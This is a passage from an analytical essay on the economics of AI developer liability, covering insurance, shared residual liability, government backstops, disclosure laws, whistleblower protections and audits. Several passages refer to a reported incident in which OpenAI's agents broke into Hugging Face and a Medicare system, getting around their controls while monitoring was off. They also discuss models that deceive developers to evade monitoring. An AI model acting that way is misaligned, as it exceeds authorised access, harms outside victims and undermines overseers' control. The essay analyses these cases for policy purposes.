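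The offer of immunity is worth little to a developer that expects to pay little in damages. Suppose the certificate requires the $1bn precaution. A developer that bears 5% of the harm expects to pay only $0.25bn in damages without the precaution, so it would not spend $1bn to get the certificate. A developer that bears all the harm expects to pay $5bn if it does nothing and $3.5bn in total if it takes the precaution without a certificate. With the certificate it would pay only $1bn, so it would accept the offer. Immunity can therefore persuade developers to accept oversight only if the law would otherwise make them pay for the harm.

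Once certified, the same developer is immune from liability, so it has no financial reason to do more than the certificate requires, even if the standard is too low. It would refuse to spend a further $0.2bn on a measure that prevented $1bn of expected harm. It would also release a model that earned it $2bn but cost society $3.5bn. Negligence has the same weaknesses, except that a court sets the standard of care instead of a certifier. The advantage of a certifier is that it can check the developer's work before anyone is hurt.

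## Harm larger than a developer can pay for: insurance and shared liability

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it would owe. The damages it could not pay don't affect its decisions, and the victims bear that loss.

An AI disaster could make even a very rich company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it caused. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn.

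### How limited assets weaken liability

In the earlier example, a release carries a 1% chance of $500bn of harm, and a $1bn precaution halves that chance. If the developer is strictly liable for all the harm but has only $100bn of assets, it expects to pay $1bn in damages without the precaution and $0.5bn with it. It therefore declines to spend $1bn to save $0.5bn, although the precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $2.5bn.

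If A stands for the developer's assets, and A is smaller than the harm, the developer takes the precaution only if

C < d × A

With C at $1bn and d at 0.005, A has to be more than $200bn. The developer is also too willing to release the model, because releasing it without the precaution has an expected cost of $1bn to the developer and $5bn to society. Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes have the same limit, because a larger award adds no deterrence for a company that couldn't pay the smaller one.

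Limited assets do encourage spending on safety in one small way. Victims can't later take money that the developer has already spent, so safety effectively costs it slightly less than the full price. In the example, there is a 0.5% chance that the developer would have lost the $1bn anyway, which lowers the effective cost to $0.995bn. This makes almost no difference when disasters are rare.

### What compulsory insurance would have to do

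A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay, so the law may have to require insurance. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, for example, recommends making it compulsory for certain AI applications.

Suppose the developer must insure against the full $500bn, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium then works like the tax on expected harm. It falls from $5bn to $2.5bn if the developer takes the precaution, so the developer takes it. The developer couldn't pay for the full harm in the unlikely event that it happened, but it can pay the premium, which it owes either way.

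A smaller policy could also work, as long as the insurer and the developer would together pay at least $200bn after a disaster. A $100bn policy would be enough if victims could also claim the developer's own $100bn once the policy ran out. Otherwise, the policy would have to cover the full $200bn.

As with the tax, the developer saves nothing by taking a precaution that the insurer can't see. Without insurance, the precaution would save it $0.5bn, so insurance weakens its incentive to take it. Insurers can limit this moral hazard with a deductible, the amount of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. But even with a $50bn deductible, the precaution would save the developer only $0.25bn.

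Like a flat tax, a premium that ignores care can still deter some releases that aren't worth the risk.

### Insurers as regulators

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover it. Where insurance is compulsory, refusal keeps a company out of business, much as a regulator's refusal to approve a product would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of cyber insurers that require customers to use more than a password to log in. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road-safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

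A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, whether or not the customer could have prevented the harm. It can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win lawsuits. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who conceal damaging information, and that insurers against employment claims mostly coach employers on how to avoid lawsuits. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may want safety standards to stay low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. Insurers gain less from such tactics under strict liability, which is one reason Trout prefers it.

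David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability after staff had reported a safety problem internally. The threat of losing cover would give executives a reason to fix safety problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

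Trout argues that insurance can raise the level of care only if something has already pushed it too low. The insurer must then do more to increase care than the cover does to reduce it. He expects this to happen mainly with rare disasters that harm outsiders, since customers already press companies to prevent frequent accidents that harm customers. He finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses under these conditions:

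- They cover a few large policyholders, so it is worth studying each one. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones.
- They specialise in one industry, or are mutuals, which belong to their policyholders.
- They have few competitors. Otherwise, a rival can offer a lower premium to a customer that the first insurer has paid to make safer.
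- The law makes clear who is liable, preferably without requiring proof of fault.

His best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the findings of government inspectors. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers were closer to the truth.

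This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of a rare disaster. It is weaker evidence that insurers made reactors safer, because government inspectors and the industry's own safety body also checked the plants.

In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes led to more pollution, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have led to less. In a study of car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurers monitor them, and they became a further 30% safer once monitored.

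Insurers can't charge for a kind of AI disaster they haven't imagined, and they have done badly with dangers they didn't foresee. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Trout points out that governments and markets didn't foresee the attacks either.

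### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout concludes that insurance could make leading AI developers more careful, but only if governments intervene. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

Trout would require a few leading developers each to buy at least $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's decisions. Insurers have told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but he expects the market to fail much above $500m. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool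 if the developers don't.

Trout thinks, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness matters less than the race for market share, the ease of copying safety research and founders' overconfidence. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of insurance cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much themselves, while several start-ups probably could not. His figures date from mid-2025, and the largest start-ups have grown a great deal since.

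His conclusion is convincing for a $20bn loss but not for a much larger one. In the example, adding $20bn of cover to the developer's $100bn of assets raises the saving from the precaution only from $0.5bn to $0.6bn. The developer would still be judgment-proof, and the insurance would be too small to change its decision.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for a $2bn policy. Halving a 1% risk saves the insurer an expected $10m, so it can't offer a discount close to the $1bn cost of the precaution. A pool with no competitors could make the precaution a condition of cover. A mutual might be less strict, since it would belong to the developers who had to pay for the precaution. The policy might therefore do more good by funding specialists to study rare disasters than by changing developers' premiums.

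### The insurance market in 2026

Munich Re, a large German company that mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50m policy would cover 0.25% of a $20bn claim. In the example, the policy would add only $250,000 to what the developer saves by taking the $1bn precaution.

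Much of the existing cover is unintentional. Many ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover losses the insurer never considered. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. Carrier Management (2026) described a report which found that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. Careful and careless companies therefore pay the same for this cover, which weakens their incentive to take care.

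Insurers have started to remove cover for harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that one version excludes claims for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation, while another leaves bodily injury covered. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

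CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they are excluding AI instead of setting standards that companies could meet to get cover. But exclusions don't necessarily make companies less careful. A company that loses cover whose price didn't reflect its AI risk has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them, provided it has enough money to pay.

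RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It found that businesses are adopting AI quickly while the market for insuring it remains fragmented. Most of the incidents involved misinformation, and the lawsuits were mainly about intellectual property. Insurers can use this record to price common harms but can learn little from it about catastrophes.

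Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, studied four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he considers operational errors insurable if their causes are clear and the losses limited. It is much harder to insure failures that affect many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events with little history. Reported cases grew between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns that this growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, so insurers should not treat it as the rate at which risk is growing.

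Many of the more dramatic claims about this market come from companies that sell AI cover (AIUC, Testudo, Armilla and Munich Re) and brokers (Aon, Marsh and Gallagher Re). They all benefit if developers believe that their liabilities are enormous and their existing policies inadequate. The Wall Street Journal story attributes the estimate of tens or hundreds of billions to AI insurers without explaining how they reached it. Testudo's chief executive also told the newspaper that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". That claim is easier to believe, since Eling and RAND found similar gaps and an insurer has little reason to understate what it can sell.

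### Why losses from shared models are hard to pool

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1m through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, an insurer covering all of them can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100m. The total will rarely exceed $130m, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The average cost is still $100m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. It would need $10bn available while collecting only about $100m a year in premiums. Adding more customers that use the same model makes the possible loss bigger without making it easier to predict.

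Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company. The larger danger is a fault in a widely used AI model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning that such failures could spread quickly across industries and countries. Insurers can cover losses from a hurricane in Florida with premiums from places it doesn't reach, but businesses in all those places may use the same model.

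Insuring developers directly is even harder because there are so few of them that an insurer would have to spread the cost of a disaster over time. At a premium of $5bn per release, it would take 100 releases to cover one $500bn disaster, which might happen after the second release. Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1tn, so one such disaster would use up nearly half of it.

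No insurance policy could cover human extinction because, as the Hindustan Times article *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* points out, nobody would be left to pay the claim.

### Other ways to cover the loss

Governments could make someone other than an insurer responsible for the part of the loss that a developer can't pay. The table compares the main options using the same $500bn disaster. It assumes that the developer has $100bn of assets unless the law requires more, and that shared liability covers five developers with $100bn each.

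| Arrangement | Who bears the last dollar of the loss | What the developer saves by taking the $1bn precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Victims | $0.5bn |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects care | Insurers | $2.5bn |
| Full insurance, with a flat premium | Insurers | Nothing |
| Minimum assets of $200bn | Victims | $1bn |
| Shared residual liability | Other developers | $0.5bn, while the others save $2bn |
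| Free government backstop above the developer's assets | Taxpayers | $0.5bn |
| Government backstop with a premium that reflects care | Taxpayers | $2.5bn |
| Liability capped at $20bn | Victims, or taxpayers if the government compensates them | $0.1bn |

A minimum asset rule would bar companies from developing the most advanced AI unless they could pay a set amount in damages. Nobody would have to check how careful the developer was, because its own money would be at stake. Trout notes that, in theory, such a rule may work better than insurance when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, as in the example, while insurance may work better when the company mainly controls how much harm an accident does.

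Requiring developers to hold $200bn in assets would exclude all but the richest companies. The assets would also have to keep their value after a disaster, which software and a skilled workforce might not. An optimistic developer would still skip the precaution, as it would under strict liability. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. That is only his intuition, but neither sum would change the developer's decision in the example.

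### Shared liability among developers

Friedman proposes that when a leading developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the other leading developers should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the funds that US states use to pay customers of failed insurance companies. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on information such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

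With five developers of equal size and risk, the one that caused the disaster would pay its $100bn, and the other four would pay $100bn each. The responsible developer's own incentive would not change, but its precaution would now save each of the others an expected $0.5bn. If each of them contributed $0.15bn towards the precaution, all five would be better off. Bargaining of the kind Coase described is much easier among five companies than among millions of possible victims.

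The other developers would also have reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. They have the expertise to judge whether a rival's safety work is genuine, but they could do so only if the rival let them see it, and developers want to keep their methods secret from rivals most of all. Friedman's formula wouldn't solve this problem, because computing power, model size and revenue don't show whether a developer took the precaution.

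Cooperation could also become collusion. Companies that regularly discuss safety could agree to delay products to protect profits, or set standards that new competitors can't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under US competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Officials would then have to judge whether companies were delaying a product for safety or for profit.

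Developers might also cooperate to avoid liability. If a court held one of them responsible for the disaster, each of the others would lose $100bn, so they would all benefit from hiding evidence of fault or weakening the law. Friedman acknowledges that his proposal has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

Friedman would normally make the responsible developer use up everything it owns before the others had to pay. He considers exceptions, such as when bankruptcy would interrupt important safety research or let a less careful company buy the developer's technology. But if the others started paying once damages reached $50bn, the responsible developer would save only $0.25bn by taking the precaution. Friedman suggests making the developer repay the others over time, which would restore part of its incentive to take the precaution.

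### Government backstops and the nuclear model

Some people in the industry have called for the US government to pay for AI losses above a certain amount. If the government paid only after the developer had lost everything, it would compensate victims without changing the developer's incentives. If it started paying at $20bn and the developer owed nothing beyond that, the developer would save $0.1bn by taking the precaution. Even without a formal promise, companies may take more risks if they expect the government to rescue them.

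Charging for the backstop could help. In the example, the government would cover the $400bn that the developer couldn't pay, for a premium of $4bn without the precaution and $2bn with it. The precaution would then save the developer $2bn in premiums and $0.5bn in its own expected losses, a total of $2.5bn, which is the precaution's full value to society. Trout compares such a premium to a Pigouvian tax, and setting either one would require information about the risk and the developer's care. A fixed charge would not have this effect. The US oil spill fund, for example, collects a set amount per barrel, however careful the company is.

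The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined several of these arrangements for nuclear power. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to provide it. The Act required reactor operators to buy insurance, directed claims to them and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed the pool that became American Nuclear Insurers. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with shared liability: every reactor operator contributes if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on the reactor involved.

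The Act also caps the total that victims can claim. Victims bear any loss above the cap unless Congress compensates them, so operators have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. The United States relies on its nuclear regulator to make up for this by licensing reactors and inspecting them throughout their operation. AI developers need no comparable licence, so a cap on their liability would weaken one of the few financial reasons they have to prevent a catastrophe.

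## Disclosure rules and incident reporting

Regulators, courts and insurers can respond to how careful a developer is only if they know about it. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish some of what they know and report some of it in confidence. In theory, such rules might be unnecessary, because a company with good news has a reason to publish it and buyers can treat silence as bad news.

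### Why good news should come out by itself

Economists call this result unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate papers in 1981. Suppose three developers have tested their AI systems. Customers who knew the results would pay $120 a year for the first system, $80 for the second and $40 for the third, but they don't know which is which. If nobody publishes, customers pay the average, $80. The silent group then shrinks:

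1. The first developer publishes its results, which raises its price from $80 to $120.
2. Customers now expect a silent developer's system to be worth $60 on average, so the second developer publishes and gets $80.
3. Only the third developer is still silent, so customers can work out that its system is worth $40.

This works only if customers can check what a developer publishes. Otherwise, the third developer could also claim to be worth $120. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but not one that never leaves the company.

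Publishing must also be cheap. If it cost the equivalent of $30 a licence, the second developer would spend $30 to gain $20, so neither it nor the third would publish. A table of safety results costs little to produce, but publishing it may help rivals, attackers or people suing the company.

Customers must also notice when a developer discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. Players with low numbers often hid them, and the players guessing the hidden numbers guessed too high on average.

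Finally, customers must know that the developer has results to publish. Suppose a silent developer is equally likely to have bad results or to have run no tests, and an untested system is worth $80 on average. Customers then pay $60 for a silent developer's system, so the third developer, whose system is worth $40, gains $20 by hiding its results. In AI safety, customers often can't tell whether a developer has results to publish, because outsiders rarely know which dangers it has tested for.

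### Who can act on the information

A law can require publication and punish false statements, but even perfect disclosure to customers wouldn't change the developer's decision in the running example. Customers don't bear the harm to outsiders, so they would pay as much as before, and the $1bn precaution would still save the developer only $0.125bn.

To change the decision, somebody would have to use the information to make skipping the precaution cost the developer at least another $0.875bn:

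- A regulator could refuse to approve the release.
- Victims could use the published records to win more lawsuits, which would raise the developer's share of the harm.
- An insurer covering the full harm could lower its premium by $2.5bn for a developer that took the precaution.
- Staff could resign, and voters could demand stricter laws.

Investors would react mainly if they expected one of these groups to make the company pay. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that large customers could write safety standards into their purchasing contracts. This would help outsiders if the customer cared about their interests, as a government might.

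### What the laws require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500m.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of general-purpose models and has stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, explains that developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

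The table compares the main duties. The American columns follow the statutes, using AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), for California and the New York State Senate's text for New York.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summary of training content |
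| Confidential documents | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a filing on ownership and contacts | Technical documentation and, under the Code, safety frameworks and model reports |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
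| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They define an incident narrowly, as one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
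- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

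The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1bn of damage, so only the last definition might cover it. The agents got around their controls, but OpenAI could argue that they hadn't deceived it in the sense the law requires. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers also report near misses, which existing databases of AI incidents don't track.

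The American laws also require developers to report incidents to officials, but not to victims. After OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in, it took 29 days to tell the Australian agency involved. If New York's rule had been in force and covered the incident, officials in New York would have known within three days, but the agency might still have had to wait.

Both states require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises ten weeks of testing and does eight breaks the law, even though it tests longer than a company that complies by promising six weeks and doing six. New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation, which could help if the frameworks turn out to be vague.

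The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of safety. A $1m fine is about 0.11% of the $0.875bn needed to change the developer's decision in the example. An amendment cut the fines allowed under New York's law from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In Europe, a developer with $30bn of annual turnover could face a fine of $0.9bn, which would be just enough to change its decision if it were certain to be caught. European law also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks they find, so a developer could be fined for failing to take the precaution itself.

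### Enforcement in 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. In September, a Commission spokesman said that it could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

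The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier, although companies have longer to comply for models already on sale by then. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

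Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

In an early complaint, the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an allegation, but the group could make it because OpenAI's commitments were public.

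California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in became public. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

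Bonta sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, much older and broader grounds than SB 53. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. This is an argument about an externality, and a court could act on it in ways that customers could not.

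OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger, and it may also have wanted its rivals to face the same scrutiny.

### Telling investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must already tell investors about important risks. They file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and announce certain events on a shorter form, the 8-K, within four business days. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI incidents to the 8-K and a section on AI risks and oversight to the 10-K. They model this on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they believe has made reports of cyberattacks faster and easier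 to compare.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and found that 67% were positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. This shows that investors hear mostly good news about AI through these forms. Many of the filings announced business deals or financial results, so their positive tone doesn't show that companies were hiding bad news.

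Under securities law, whether a company must disclose a risk depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts judge this by considering both how likely an event is and how large it would be. In the running example, the developer has a 1% chance of losing $25bn, or an expected loss of $0.25bn. If the company is worth $500bn, that is 0.05% of its value, which investors might reasonably ignore. The expected harm to outsiders is $4.75bn. Securities law may therefore not require a company to disclose a risk when most of the harm would fall on people other than its investors.

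It also misses most of what happens at private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic were when Strauss and colleagues wrote. A company must usually report publicly once it has 2,000 shareholders, a threshold that a 2012 law raised from 500. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder, but Strauss and colleagues want to count the people behind it. OpenAI would have to report anyway if it sold shares to the public as planned.

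### Models used inside the company

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a public report when a developer makes a new model available to others, but not when it uses one only internally. Officials receive summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessments would have nothing to summarise, although it must have and follow a framework that explains how it assesses those risks.

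The laws don't specify what such a summary should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how do the internal models compare with those on sale, and what share of the company's internal AI use do they account for?
- **Use:** how long do they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review?
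- **Safeguards:** has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitoring software?
- **Governance:** who can use the models, and what uses does the company forbid?

An answer from OpenAI about monitoring would have been useful before the Hugging Face break-in, because the company wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests involved. But a quarterly report might have come too late, and officials would have had to ask about tests as well as everyday work. Charnock and colleagues also accept that honest answers could damage a company's reputation. They argue that developers still gain by finding problems early, but developers could look for them without telling anyone.

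### Employees who speak up

Employees can see precautions that outsiders can't. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

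These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a dangerous experiment by chance might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but might not if the experiment was legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to the press.

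New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### More disclosure and safer conduct

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by university researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test and a different group. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

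IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures how much a company reveals, not how safe its models are, so a developer could get full marks for describing safeguards that don't work.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks didn't specify a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, or the capabilities that would make it pause development. The study measures safety more directly than the index does, but it still assesses what companies wrote and not whether they followed it.

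Neither study can show whether disclosure laws prevent accidents. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already published a safety framework, but had still left its monitoring software switched off. This one incident doesn't show that the law is useless, since there might have been more without it.

### How disclosure rules can backfire

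*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. With the earlier prices, suppose a developer hasn't yet tested its system, and the results are equally likely to make it worth $120, $80 or $40. If the developer can hide the $40 result, it can then sell for $60, the price customers pay when a developer discloses nothing. Its expected price with testing is about $87, compared with $60 without, so it has a financial reason to test.

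If the law requires developers to publish every test result, customers know that a developer that publishes nothing hasn't run any tests, so they pay it $80. A developer that tests will get $120, $80 or $40, which also averages $80, so it gains nothing from testing and won't spend money on it. The European Union avoids this problem for models with systemic risk by requiring developers to run the tests.

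Developers may also publish only favorable test results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It will pass at least one 99.9% of the time, so its developer will almost always have a good result to show. Requiring developers to list their tests in advance and report every result would make it harder to mislead readers this way. SB 53 partly does this by requiring summaries of the assessments a developer carries out under its framework, but the developer still chooses what goes into the framework.

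Disclosure could also speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed it was moving much more of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, seeing a rival's progress can help firms slow down together. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries, delaying sensitive details or giving them only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

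Confidential reporting protects secrets but leaves fewer people able to act on the reports. California and New York exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. Insurers, victims and voters will see only anonymized totals, which California must publish each year from 2027 and New York from 2028. If the regulator reads a report and does nothing, nobody else is likely to find out.

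Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a middle course in which governments would receive details of how developers train their models. Test results, incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own in return. Reports to these groups could leave out the company's name to protect its reputation, though with so few leading developers, readers might still guess it.

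Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from reporting. If reporting a danger freed the developer from paying for the resulting harm, the precaution in the example would no longer save the developer even $0.125bn. A narrower rule could stop victims from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways. Developers would then have less to fear from reporting but would still pay for harm that victims could prove.

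## Audits, certification and rules that draw out private information

Disclosure laws rely on developers to describe their own work, whereas in an audit somebody else checks it. An auditor can check a company's claims, for example by comparing published test results with its records, and can find out whether the company does what it promised. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found that OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on the tests.

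### When an audit deters

In the running example, the developer gains $0.875bn by skipping the precaution, because it saves the $1bn cost and expects to pay only $0.125bn more in damages. If p is the chance that an audit discovers the skipped precaution and F is the penalty, the developer takes the precaution when

p × F > C − s × d × H

The right-hand side is the $0.875bn. Any penalty above that sum is enough if the audit is certain to discover the omission, but the penalty has to exceed $8.75bn if the chance of discovery is 10%.

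Auditors can also accuse a careful developer by mistake. If this happens with probability f, taking care reduces the expected penalty by only (p − f) × F, so this becomes the left-hand side. With a 50% chance of catching a careless developer and a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a careful one, the penalty has to exceed about $2.2bn instead of $1.75bn.

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires audits, but its fines are far below these sums. The Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps them at $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, as New York does. Even if auditors caught every violation, a developer would have to commit nearly 300 before the fines exceeded what it saved by skipping the precaution.

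Blocking a release is a much stronger penalty. Suppose the model would earn the developer $6bn before safety costs and damages. If the regulator blocks the release whenever an audit finds that the developer skipped the precaution, a chance of discovery just over 15% is enough to deter the developer from skipping it.

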